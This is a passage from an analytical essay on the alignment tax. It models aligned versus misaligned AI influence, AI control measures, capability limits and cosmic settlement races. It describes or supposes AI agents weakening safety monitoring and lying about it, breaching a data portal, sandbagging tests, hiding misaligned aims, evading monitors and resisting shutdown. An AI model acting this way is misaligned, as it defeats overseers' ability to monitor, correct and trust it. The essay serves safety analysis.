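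This seems right as far as it goes, but testing counts as a tax only beyond the point where it improves the product. If the safe setting adds a tax of 0.1%, the dial will still exist but hardly matter. The argument therefore supports the claim that the tax never reaches zero, which Cotton-Barratt can accept. It would contradict him only if the tax remained large in mature systems.

A misaligned AI would face some of the same trade-offs. If it builds a more capable successor, it has to make sure the successor shares its aim, and it may need to test and monitor its own copies. The tax in the share model should include only the aligned side's additional burden. That difference could be small for testing and large for human approval, which a misaligned AI does not need.

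The adjustable settings also matter because people choose them, and more people will comply with a 0.1% tax than with an 80% one at any level of enforcement. Critics of the tax metaphor reply that a safeguard with a higher tax may be better for society if outsiders can verify its setting, because a government can then punish those who lower it.

### Obedience and competition

Wei Dai sees a tension between corrigibility and long-term competition, which could make one part of the alignment tax grow over time. The better the AI becomes at strategy compared with its users, the more it loses by deferring to their mistakes, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes.

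Christiano had answered that users could give broad instructions, but Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described AIs that follow much narrower wishes, like scheduling an appointment or fixing a particular bug the way the user would want. Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano replied that the narrow designs were only a step in training, and that the AI people finally used would learn from an even smarter AI and serve the preferences its users would have on reflection.

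The alignment tax depends on whether users must understand an AI's plans or only evaluate them. If an AI may carry out only plans that its users understand, it cannot use strategies beyond human understanding, so the tax rises with its intelligence. It can use such strategies if users only have to evaluate its plans, perhaps with help from other AIs. The tax is then much lower, but users are relying on any AIs that help them to be honest.

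Dai thought this version also weakened the meaning of corrigibility. Originally, it meant that someone could always shut the AI down by pressing a button. An AI that serves its users' preferences on reflection might decide, rightly or wrongly, that they would want it to keep running, and so resist. Christiano denied that corrigibility just meant satisfying those preferences, since people also want to stay in control. The disagreement suggests there may be another tradeoff between safety and competitiveness, because an AI that always obeys the button protects people most but would probably compete less well than one that acts on its own idea of what they want.

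### Costs that come from good values

Carlsmith's worry about good values would remain even if people solved all these problems. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, he distinguished the labour someone does from the values that direct it. A security guard does the work of protecting a family's children, but the parents' concern for the children directs that work. In the same way, highly competitive AIs could earn money and fight wars on behalf of human values, even if people were no longer competitive workers.

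The technical alignment tax is the cost of getting AI to serve the chosen values. Carlsmith distinguishes it from a cost that comes from the values themselves. For instance, someone who refuses to deceive or harm innocent people gives up strategies that a less scrupulous rival can use. Better alignment research cannot remove this second cost, because an AI that used those strategies would no longer be serving the chosen values.

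Not all values create such a handicap. Carlsmith compares someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually use them for. Values about the final use of resources are therefore little hindrance during the competition. Rules about how to compete are a greater hindrance, and so is a commitment to look after people along the way, since that commitment has to be met every year.

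These disadvantages could still shrink if competitors faced the same constraints. Laws against fraud make honesty less of a disadvantage because dishonest firms risk punishment. Such laws would also work against a misaligned AI for as long as someone could enforce them. Carlsmith's more extreme case, in which values favour nothing except expansion, is harder to address this way.

### Saving costly safeguards for dangerous tasks

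One way to reduce the tax is to use expensive safeguards only where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the proposal for a concentrated safety tax. If a fraction f of tasks costs k times as much as usual, the average overhead is f × (k − 1). Making 1% of tasks 20 times as expensive adds 19%, while making 0.1% of them 100 times as expensive adds about 10%.

For that price, a developer could have several independent AIs check every step, or use a slower model vetted much more thoroughly. Companies already let only a few trusted employees access their bank accounts and make everyone else submit requests. They could design AI systems the same way, so that dangerous decisions pass through a few well-guarded points. Governments might require approved AI agents for certain steps in AI development.

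A 19% overhead is about as large as that of OpenAI's monitoring, so the proposal's overhead is low only compared with using the same safeguards everywhere. If a developer had to flag 5% of all tasks to catch the dangerous 1%, the false alarms would raise the overhead to 95%. A misaligned AI could also try to divide a dangerous project into steps that all looked ordinary.

The tasks that need the most protection may also matter most for growth. Building the next generation of AI is an obvious candidate for the dangerous 1%. If those tasks took 20 times as long and everything else had to wait for them, the delay could be much worse than one would expect from the average, just as an hour of human approval becomes a bottleneck. Using 20 times as much computing power on them without slowing them down would avoid this. Concentrated safeguards therefore look most promising when developers can spend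 more money instead of more time.

### Treating deference as temporary

Another option is to ask AI to defer to people only until they have good reason to trust its judgement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells them to generally put safety first when their aims conflict, by which it means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Its stated reason is that today's models may be mistaken or have flawed values. That reason would no longer hold if people could verify a model's values and judgement.

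If it worked, this would reduce the parts of the tax that seem most likely to grow. People would need to approve less work and could loosen restraints. Dai's tension would ease because the AI could act on a better understanding of what its users want. The burden of protecting people would remain, along with any disadvantage that came from good values.

Deciding when the phase is over is difficult. Competition will encourage developers to declare it over early, and a misaligned AI that hides well would produce much of the same reassuring evidence as an aligned one. The share model gives a rough idea of how cautious developers should be. Suppose the aligned side has 99% of all influence and faces a 5% tax for oversight. Ten more years of oversight, at a growth rate of 0.5, would reduce its share to about 98.7%. If it ended oversight now and systems controlling 30% of its resources turned out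 to be misaligned, its share would fall to about 69%.

On these numbers, assuming ten more years would be enough to find the misaligned systems, ending oversight now is better only if the chance of such a mistake is below about 1%. If the extra years would reveal nothing new, waiting would only add to the cost.

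## Turning a temporary lead into a lasting one

More years of oversight help the aligned side only if they add up to decisive time, enough to secure a lead that later differences in growth cannot undo. In the share model, L(T) is the logarithm of the ratio of aligned to misaligned influence at time T, when the misaligned side's handicaps end. Let R be the total growth the aligned side will still lose to the alignment tax after T, measured in years. A 5% tax that lasts 20 years, for instance, makes R one year. The aligned side stays ahead for good if:

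L(T) > g·R

With a lead of 99 to 1, L(T) is about 4.6. If g is 0.5, the aligned side can lose up to 9.2 years of growth and stay ahead. If the two sides started level and the aligned side used a five-year handicap to reach 70.6%, as in the earlier table, it can lose only 1.75 years. A 5% tax would use up those 1.75 years in 35 years, and a 20% tax would do so in less than nine years.

People could meet this condition by cutting the tax, stopping misaligned systems, or delaying T to give themselves longer to do either. Better defences would also help, because the formula assumes that neither side steals from the other.

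### Cutting the tax in time

The tax can still be well above zero when the handicaps end, as long as it keeps falling. If it halves every two years after T, R is about 2.9 times the tax at T. The aligned side with 70.6% could then keep its lead with a tax of up to 60% at T. It would lose that lead after 175 years if the tax stayed at 1%.

For the tax to keep falling, safety research has to keep up with new systems. Its methods must work on AI more capable than the systems they were tested on, and people must be able to tell whether the methods work. AI companies expect AI to do much of this research.

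Cotra examined that plan in an interview for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, recorded in October 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, said every major AI company has the same safety plan, which is to use AI to make AI safe once it becomes powerful and dangerous. Cotra would shift a great deal of AI labour from making AI smarter to working on alignment, defending against biological and cyber attacks, and helping political institutions adapt.

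Cotra thinks the basic principle of the plan is sound, even though it seems circular. Cars helped the police as well as criminals, and the people who look for break-ins and security flaws use computers just as hackers do. Similarly, early AI systems could help people align and control the next generation, which could then help with the one after that.

People may have little time to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Cotra thinks a year or less could pass between AI automating AI research and superintelligence that nobody can control, although she also mentioned windows of two and six years. Errors could also build up from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%. People could improve those odds by catching mistakes along the way, but a misaligned generation would have reason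 to hide them.

Companies might also fail to move the labour. Wiblin pointed out that none of them had committed to redirecting a specific share of their AI labour. Suppose a company's AI can do the work of 10,000 researchers, and cutting the tax to a safe level takes 2,000 researcher-years. If the company assigns half of this labour to it, the work takes about five months. If it assigns 5%, the work takes four years. In either case, the company could truthfully say it was using AI for safety research.

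Outsiders would also need to know when the window had opened. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have released the model. She would also like to know what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, since that would indicate how much authority companies were giving it. She doubts that test scores alone would make anyone sound the alarm. Faster research inside the companies would be a much clearer sign, but it would come late.

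### How much research AI can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some of this information. The company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

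In November OpenAI published a second report under the same title. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents finished without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

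These rates are still low for anyone who wants to leave a whole project to AI. If a project consisted of five two-to-four-hour tasks and success on one did not affect the others, an agent would finish all five unaided about 2% of the time. In March the figure would have been about 0.06%, so it rose more than thirtyfold in seven months. That supports Cotra's view that the change could come quickly once it begins.

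Success rates also vary with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development. In its September report, OpenAI said that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that agents did very little high-level planning. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

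None of these figures measures safety research separately. OpenAI also based its September success rates only on tasks whose outcome it could establish. That is reasonable for measuring coding, but much alignment research has no such outcome. For example, researchers cannot check an argument that a model has no hidden aims the way they can check a program by running it.

This is why Redwood Research expects careless work by AI to harm safety research more than capabilities research. It thinks the difference is modest now but will grow as companies fix the faults that matter most to customers. Training rewards AI for appearing to succeed, which is easier than succeeding when results are hard to check. A second copy of the AI can review the work, but a misleading write-up sometimes convinces the reviewer too, even one told to look for that type of cheating.

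The post is based mostly on experience with two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Redwood Research gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like those in the post, and a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. It thought similar problems would very likely remain on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. People may need help most with these tasks.

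This could raise the tax. For example, if a company spends 20% of its research effort on safety and 80% on capabilities, and AI then makes capabilities research ten times as productive but safety research only five times as productive, the company would have to spend a third of its effort on safety to keep the same ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress. If it stayed at 20%, its safety research would move faster than before but still fall behind its capabilities research.

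Redwood Research expects that once AI reaches a certain level of capability, people will have to hand almost all safety work to it quickly. They would then be relying on AI most for the work that is hardest for them to check. The OpenAI figures make it plausible that AI will provide enough labour in time, but they give little reason to trust that labour on the hardest questions.

### Finding and stopping misaligned systems

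People could also make their lead last without removing the tax. Christiano ends his post on the strategy-stealing assumption by pointing out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority it can restrain. If people shut down every misaligned system, a permanent tax would no longer make them lose influence relative to a rival, though they would have to stop new misaligned systems from appearing.

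People would need to find the misaligned systems while they could still be stopped, and enough of the people in control would have to agree to act. An AI's owner may object because the system earns money, and a government may object because the system runs part of its army. If a warning persuaded the engineers but not the owner, the system would keep running.

Even partial success would help a great deal. If people removed 80% of the misaligned side's influence, L would rise by about 1.6, which would postpone parity by about 64 years with g at 0.5 and a permanent 5% tax. The gain would be smaller if the remaining systems learned from the others' failure, or if people stopped looking, thinking they had found everything.

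People who catch a misaligned system might retrain it until it passes the test it failed, which could remove the misaligned aim or teach the system to hide it. Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often without making it take fewer, which suggests that the second outcome is a real possibility. Withdrawing the whole family of models is safer, but it costs the developer much more and may still leave a fault in their training methods.

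### Defences and slower automation

Some misaligned systems may survive any search, so the aligned side would need defences that still work after T. A defence helps make a lead permanent if maintaining it continues to take fewer resources than overcoming it. If every improvement in attack requires an improvement in defence that takes just as many resources, the defence only adds to the aligned side's long-run tax.

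Some defences also take a long time to build, however much AI labour people have. Suppose AI can design a vaccine in a week, but a factory to make it takes 18 months to build. If people have only a year after AI research speeds up, they must start building the factory at least six months before the speed-up. Cotra therefore recommends working now on whatever has a long lead time and leaving to AI the work it will be able to do quickly.

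Automating more slowly, for instance by keeping human crews in power stations, would delay T and give people longer to do all of this. The extra time helps most while safety research is reducing the tax, because a few more years could then be enough to satisfy L(T) > g·R. If the tax is permanent, the extra time only postpones parity.

Slowing one part of AI development may not slow the whole, though. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure research systems. In the following week, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power it used on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The total would therefore have fallen by only about 2%.

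OpenAI could restrict its most dangerous model that week without leaving much computing power idle, which is somewhat encouraging for safety measures. But restricting one model may gain less time than hoped, because work on the others may contribute to the next model. It would be better if the freed computing power went to safety research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check that a company is keeping to a limit on the share of its computing power spent on improving capabilities. Each company would log all its computing work, classify it using a mixture of AI and human judgement, and publish the share going to each category, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. In the paper's example, a company without a limit spends 66% of its computing power on improving capabilities, while a company under a limit spends 20%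 on that and 51% on serving customers.

That cut would stretch 12 months of capabilities research to about 40 if progress were proportional to computing power, or to about 22 if progress were proportional to its square root. Either would be a big gain when the window might last only a year. The cut would also answer Wiblin's complaint, because a company could commit to a percentage that outsiders could check.

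A company could abuse the classification by describing capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities research. This cautious definition would also restrict some real safety work. Counting everything as capabilities research would be simplest, but companies would then have no reason to use their remaining computing power for safety.

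### Limits that apply to every developer

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30 describes more fully what developers might agree on.

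*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal to limit how capable AI may become relative to people, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal's supporters also argue that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and say that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

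Such limits could give the aligned side decisive time because they would also apply to a misaligned AI hiding inside a developer's systems. Its capabilities would stop growing at the threshold while safety research continued. The limit would have to be high enough for AI to be useful for that research but low enough that AI couldn't escape human control. Nobody knows how far apart those two levels are, or whether AI would reach the first before the second.

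Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, read OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading seems too harsh for a first proposal, but without those details the proposal does not yet restrain anyone.

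#### How to measure the limit

OpenAI favours perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how well a model predicts text, and lower numbers are better. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads huge amounts of text and learns to predict the next word or part of a word. Its average error is the pretraining loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely options.

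Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's results, even though doing so would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called it a good candidate to be one of several measures. It has an advantage over counting computing power, because companies keep finding ways to train a stronger model with the same number of chips.

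Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

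Kaplan also objects that companies could, with almost no effort, change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that they could do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and found evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. A limit of this kind might therefore slow AI progress only a little and make the resulting AI less safe.

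He would keep loss as one measure and add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two directly affect decisive time, because an AI that can evade monitoring loses less by hiding, and faster AI research leaves people less time before the next threshold. They are also harder to measure than loss, and a misaligned AI that understood the test could deliberately do badly on it.

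Kaplan and OpenAI agree on the main point, that developers need common limits tied to their ability to oversee AI. Their disagreement over loss is technical, and they may be able to settle it by using several measures. Enforcement looks more difficult, because developers could use the same measures and still disagree on when to stop.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 changed behaviour

All of these measures depend on people acting before a disaster forces them to, and the incidents of 2026 are an early test of whether they will. Fortune reported that by October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The drop in cases after June could mean that the new safeguards were working, or that the company had not yet found or published the later ones.

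The disclosures seem to have changed OpenAI's own conduct. It paused training twice, shut down the system that ran its training environments and later restored it with tighter restrictions, and raised its standards for monitoring and alignment. These steps required real sacrifices from the company, so they are better evidence of change than a promise would be.

But the response was often slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and, according to Information Age, the government did not hear about it until September. A three-month delay is tolerable if people have 20 years, but it would use up a quarter of a one-year window. New problems also kept appearing. ABC News reported on October 20 that OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it.

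In September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, making voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. They are due to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

The dates make it easy to see whether the companies do what they promised, and because six of them accepted the same deadlines, none loses much ground to the others. However, a safety team does not itself limit how capable a company's AI becomes, and a company can leave a voluntary accord when it becomes expensive. The incidents have so far led to closer oversight and more openness, but not to an agreed limit on capabilities. They were also fairly easy to notice, whereas a misaligned AI that behaved well until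 it was ready to act would provoke no such response.

### How people could lose the time

If people don't notice that a system is misaligned, they may spend the whole period on other things, and may even give the system more computing power and authority. The plan to use AI for safety research is especially vulnerable. A misaligned AI could do careful work on most problems and careless work on the methods that might expose it, and its mistakes would look like the ordinary sloppiness that Redwood describes.

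Racing could use up the time even if everyone knew about the danger. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival could stop capabilities research and work only on safety for six months before the rival caught up. If it split its effort equally between the two, the rival would need a year to catch up. Either way, the developer would get six months' worth of full-time safety work. If that weren't enough, it would have to let the rival overtake it, persuade the rival to slow down as well, or proceed with the safety work unfinished.

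#### When the peak tax and autonomy coincide

The worst time for the alignment tax to peak is just after a misaligned AI breaks away, when safeguards slow only the aligned side. If the aligned side starts with 70.6% of influence and faces a 40% tax for the first two years after the breakaway, its share falls to about 62% when g is 0.5. It would still hold a majority, and a side that started ahead by 99 to 1 would lose very little. The more serious problem is that people would have a strong reason to skip the safeguards.

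Without the safeguards, they would keep 70.6% if their AI turned out to be aligned and about 49% if systems controlling 30% of their resources turned out to be misaligned. Judged by share alone, skipping the safeguards would be the better choice unless the chance of such misalignment were above about 42%.

People could keep the peak from coinciding with the breakaway by doing the safety work that needs the most resources early, or by holding AI below the dangerous level until that work was done. Altman and Brockman's limits might hold AI below that level if developers set the threshold low enough. Slower automation would help by moving T past the peak. But a developer that planned to start its main safety effort once AI could do most of the research would start very close to the worst moment.

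#### An early and a late end to dependence

The likelihood of this clash depends on when AI stops needing people. The table compares two possible dates, late 2031, near the start of Cotra's range, and late 2046, near the start of Lee's. In both cases, AI automates AI research at the start of 2031 (Cotra expects this in the early 2030s), and the tax then peaks at 20% for three years. Starting at the end of 2026, people have a 10% chance each year of finding a particular hidden system. The length and height of the peak and the chance of detection are invented, and growth is 0.5 a year as before.

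| | Dependence ends in late 2031 | Dependence ends in late 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left from the end of 2026 | 5 years | 20 years |
| Time left once AI automates AI research | 1 year | 16 years |
| Years of peak tax that only the aligned side pays | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in the ratio of aligned to misaligned influence during those years | 18% | None |
| Chance of finding the hidden system in time | 41% | 88% |

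In the early case, AI labour would arrive too late to do much of the safety work unless companies immediately redirected a large share of it to that work. People would have to do most of the work before 2031 with agents like those OpenAI measured in October 2026, which still need frequent help. In the late case, people could make several attempts and learn from failures that would be irreversible in the early case.

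The late case looks so favourable partly because it assumes that people can still refuse to help a misaligned AI in the 2040s. By then they may have lived with superintelligent AI for more than a decade. If the misaligned AI could persuade or force enough of them to work for it, the handicap from their refusal would have ended long before robots replaced them.

Faster AI research would not necessarily make the timing worse. If OpenAI has its automated researcher by March 2028 and the three-year peak begins then, the peak would end before late 2031, and even the early case would avoid the clash. This assumes that automated researchers would not bring T forward by speeding up work on robots, but they probably would. That schedule would also leave people only about 15 months from December 2026 to decide how much of the new labour to devote to safety.

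## Whether a lasting tax decides the long run

People may never get rid of the alignment tax, however early they start work on it. If the tax lasts and both sides survive, the outcome depends on the fourth premise of the delay argument, that relative growth decides each side's long-run influence. The share model makes this premise true by letting growth go on forever, but in reality both sides would eventually run out of things to claim.

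### How much growth is left

People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly 20 trillion times as much, so energy use could double about 44 times before it equaled the Sun's output. At the growth rate of 0.5 a year used earlier, that would take about 61 years. In the share model, an aligned side that started with 99% would reach parity after 184 or 224 years, so growth within the solar system would end long before then.

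A tax on growth has no effect once growth stops, so the aligned side's loss depends on how many doublings occur before then, not on how long they take. At 3% growth a year, 44 doublings would take about a thousand years, but the final shares would be the same as with faster growth. The table gives the aligned side's share after the time an untaxed side would take to double 44 times, if the misaligned side has no handicap.

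| Permanent tax on growth | Start at 99% | Start at 70.6% | Equal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.6% | 63.9% | 42.4% |
| 5% | 95.6% | 34.3% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

A permanent 1% tax barely matters to a side that starts far ahead. A 5% tax is tolerable for a side that starts with a 99% share but ruinous if the two sides start equal. More efficient machines would allow some growth beyond the 44 doublings, which would lower the taxed side's final share in each case.

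A group with a large lead might also keep it. A comment on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* summarises an argument that growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. A group that started with more than half of all resources and refused to trade would then gain a growing share of world output. If that is right, an aligned majority could increase its share despite a small tax, but a misaligned side with more than half of all resources would also increase its share.

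### Delay and the race for the stars

Once the solar system is full, the remaining resources are around other stars. Christiano argues that a delay of a few decades matters little on astronomical timescales. If people spend 50 years making sure their AI is safe and then have ten billion years to use what they settle, they lose one part in 200 million of that time.

That is true if nobody else wants the same stars. Suppose a misaligned AI launches its probes 50 years before the aligned side does, from the same solar system and at the same speed. Its probes reach every star 50 years earlier. If the first to arrive at a star can keep it, the aligned side gets none of the stars the AI wants.

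A late starter could make up for this with faster probes. If the AI's probes travel at 99% of the speed of light and the aligned side's at 99.99%, the aligned side's probes overtake after about 5,000 years but use about 11 times as much energy for the same mass. The Milky Way is around 100,000 light years across, so the aligned side would lose the nearest stars but win most of the galaxy. But if the AI's probes travelled at 99.9999% of the speed of light, the aligned side's probes would need about ten times as much energy to reach 99.999999%, and would take about 50 million years to catch up.

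The side with more resources can more easily bear a lasting tax. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe, the group with more resources completely shuts out the other, provided each can see what the other is doing. It also finds that a group does well to expand slowly nearby first, then use the resources it gains to go far at high speed.

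If so, the outcome depends mostly on which side is ahead when settlement begins. An aligned side with 64% at that point might end up with nearly everything, and one with 34% might end up with nearly nothing. But this requires each side to see the other's actions, and a misaligned AI that expected to lose an open race would have good reason to launch a few probes in secret.

### Hanson's burning commons

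The fear that such a race would use up the resources it was meant to win goes back to economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, a colony grows at a star for a while and then uses its resources to launch ships, which he calls seeds. If a colony can launch N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it founds N/A new colonies on average.

Hanson shows that N/A must equal 1 at the very front of the expansion. Suppose a colony there could produce 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survived. Its descendants would double in number with each generation. Any that gave up some of that growth for speed, for instance by leaving earlier with fewer seeds, would pull ahead of the front. The colonists who stay in front are therefore those who have already traded everything they could for speed, whatever their ancestors cared about. Hanson makes the same point in another essay,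 *The Great Filter*, where colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. An alignment tax would be a disadvantage in such a race, as would any concern other than speed. If aligned colonists took 1% longer for each hop between stars, they would be about ten hops behind after a thousand hops.

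The argument assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, that colonies are free to differ in what they value, and that the expansion goes on long enough for selection to work. Hanson acknowledged that other assumptions would also be reasonable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era.

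Wei Dai questioned the model on a mailing list in March 1998, asking whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

The length of each hop may matter even more. *Space races* notes that settlement distances in Hanson's model are short, so selection acts over many generations. In a model of long-range settlement, expansion takes few generations and uses limited resources. If probes can cross a galaxy in one or two hops, a 1% disadvantage per hop barely accumulates.

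### Wei Dai's button game

By 2026 Dai was using a different argument against the strategy-stealing assumption. He thought the assumption had too much influence among AI safety researchers, because Taylor's theorem needs a fixed total and technological races obviously don't have one. To show what can go wrong, he proposed a game between players A and B in which at most one can win.

A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and both losing at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. A moves first and can press a button, pass, or surrender and let B win. The button gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options, with the button now giving B the 60% chance of winning. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

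To solve the game, one starts with the last decision and works backwards.

1. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing. If B gets the button, B will press it.
2. A can foresee this. Passing is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, pressing first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2.
3. So A surrenders, and B wins without touching the button.

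A and B each have a button that would destroy everything, and A gets to use it first. A still loses, without any visible conflict, because it would mind if everything were destroyed, while B would find that no worse than losing to A.

However, the game doesn't apply to every rival. B's threat is believable only if pressing gives it more than a 50% chance of winning, since it could get 50% by passing. A then surrenders only if it thinks B's victory is more than half as good as its own. People are unlikely to think that about an AI that meant to kill everyone, but they might think it about an AI that promised them long, comfortable lives, or about another country's aligned AI.

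The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, those who care about the long run would mostly be competing for a fixed total. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Dai answered that large wars could also destroy much of what the sides were competing for, and that even without a war, a more altruistic side could not copy a rival's threat of mutual destruction.

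Greenblatt expected bargaining to be fairly easy, because he thought few of the parties would want expansion for its own sake. Dai pointed out that bargaining is easy in the button game too, and the cautious player still does badly, so a peaceful settlement can be very unequal. Another participant defended the assumption as a starting point. This participant counted only about two of Christiano's eleven ways for it to fail as involving a changing total, and thought the useful question was how much the total would change in a given case.

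### A race between two galaxies

Dai had a second game for the worry about burning resources. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each burns some amount c of what it owns on the effort, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with:

U = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B)

At A's best choice, the derivative with respect to c_A is zero, which gives c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1. The players are in identical positions, so c_A = c_B = c, and the equation becomes 1/(4c) = 1. Each burns 0.25, half of what it had, keeps the other 0.25, and wins half of the second galaxy, for a total of 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have had 1.

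Neither player gains any share from the burning, but neither can safely stop. If both burned only 0.001, either one could raise its share of the second galaxy from 50% to 67% by burning just another 0.001.

An alignment tax does little harm here because the players share the prize in proportion to effort. If each unit that A burns is only 90% as effective as B's, both still burn about 0.25, and A gets 47.4% of the second galaxy instead of 50%. If the first to arrive took everything, A could lose the whole galaxy because of the same 10% disadvantage.

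#### Fast probes and many ships

Greenblatt thought a race would use up only a small fraction of resources, because a side would need very few to send an enormous number of probes at close to top speed. He wasn't sure of this and hadn't looked into it seriously.

The arithmetic supports his claim. Accelerating a billion one-tonne probes to 99.99% of the speed of light would take about five hours of the Sun's output, if no energy were wasted. If each probe also had to carry a thousand times its own weight in fuel for slowing down, the total would be a little over six months of output. Going faster soon stops being worthwhile. A probe at 99.9999% of the speed of light needs ten times as much energy but reaches Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, only about 250 years sooner.

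Dai accepted that extra speed might bring little advantage, but argued that a side could instead send more colony ships and warships to escort them. His two-galaxy game allows this, since players need not put their effort into speed. He also suggested that direct journeys might be uncompetitive beyond, say, ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. If settlers could also turn a star's mass into energy quickly, each new colony would be able, and tempted, to race for the next galaxies.

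How much the race wastes depends heavily on how often it repeats. Suppose the two players were competing for 99 new galaxies at once instead of one. The prize would be so large that each would burn everything it had at home, but that is only 1% of the 100 galaxies. If they raced for each galaxy in turn, they could waste a large fraction every time.

One participant, who had spent some time on the question, thought there was about a 30% chance that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of a galaxy's resources. He had once thought Hanson was probably right. He noted that Hanson's papers give no estimate of the fraction lost and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. He also thought it would be hard to use up a star's long-term energy quickly. He still thought everyone was quite ignorant about the topic, which seems fair.

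### Whether defenders have the advantage

The outcome after settlement depends on whether an attacker can take a star system that someone else already holds. If defending a system takes far fewer resources than attacking it, each side keeps what it reached first, and a small tax no longer changes their shares.

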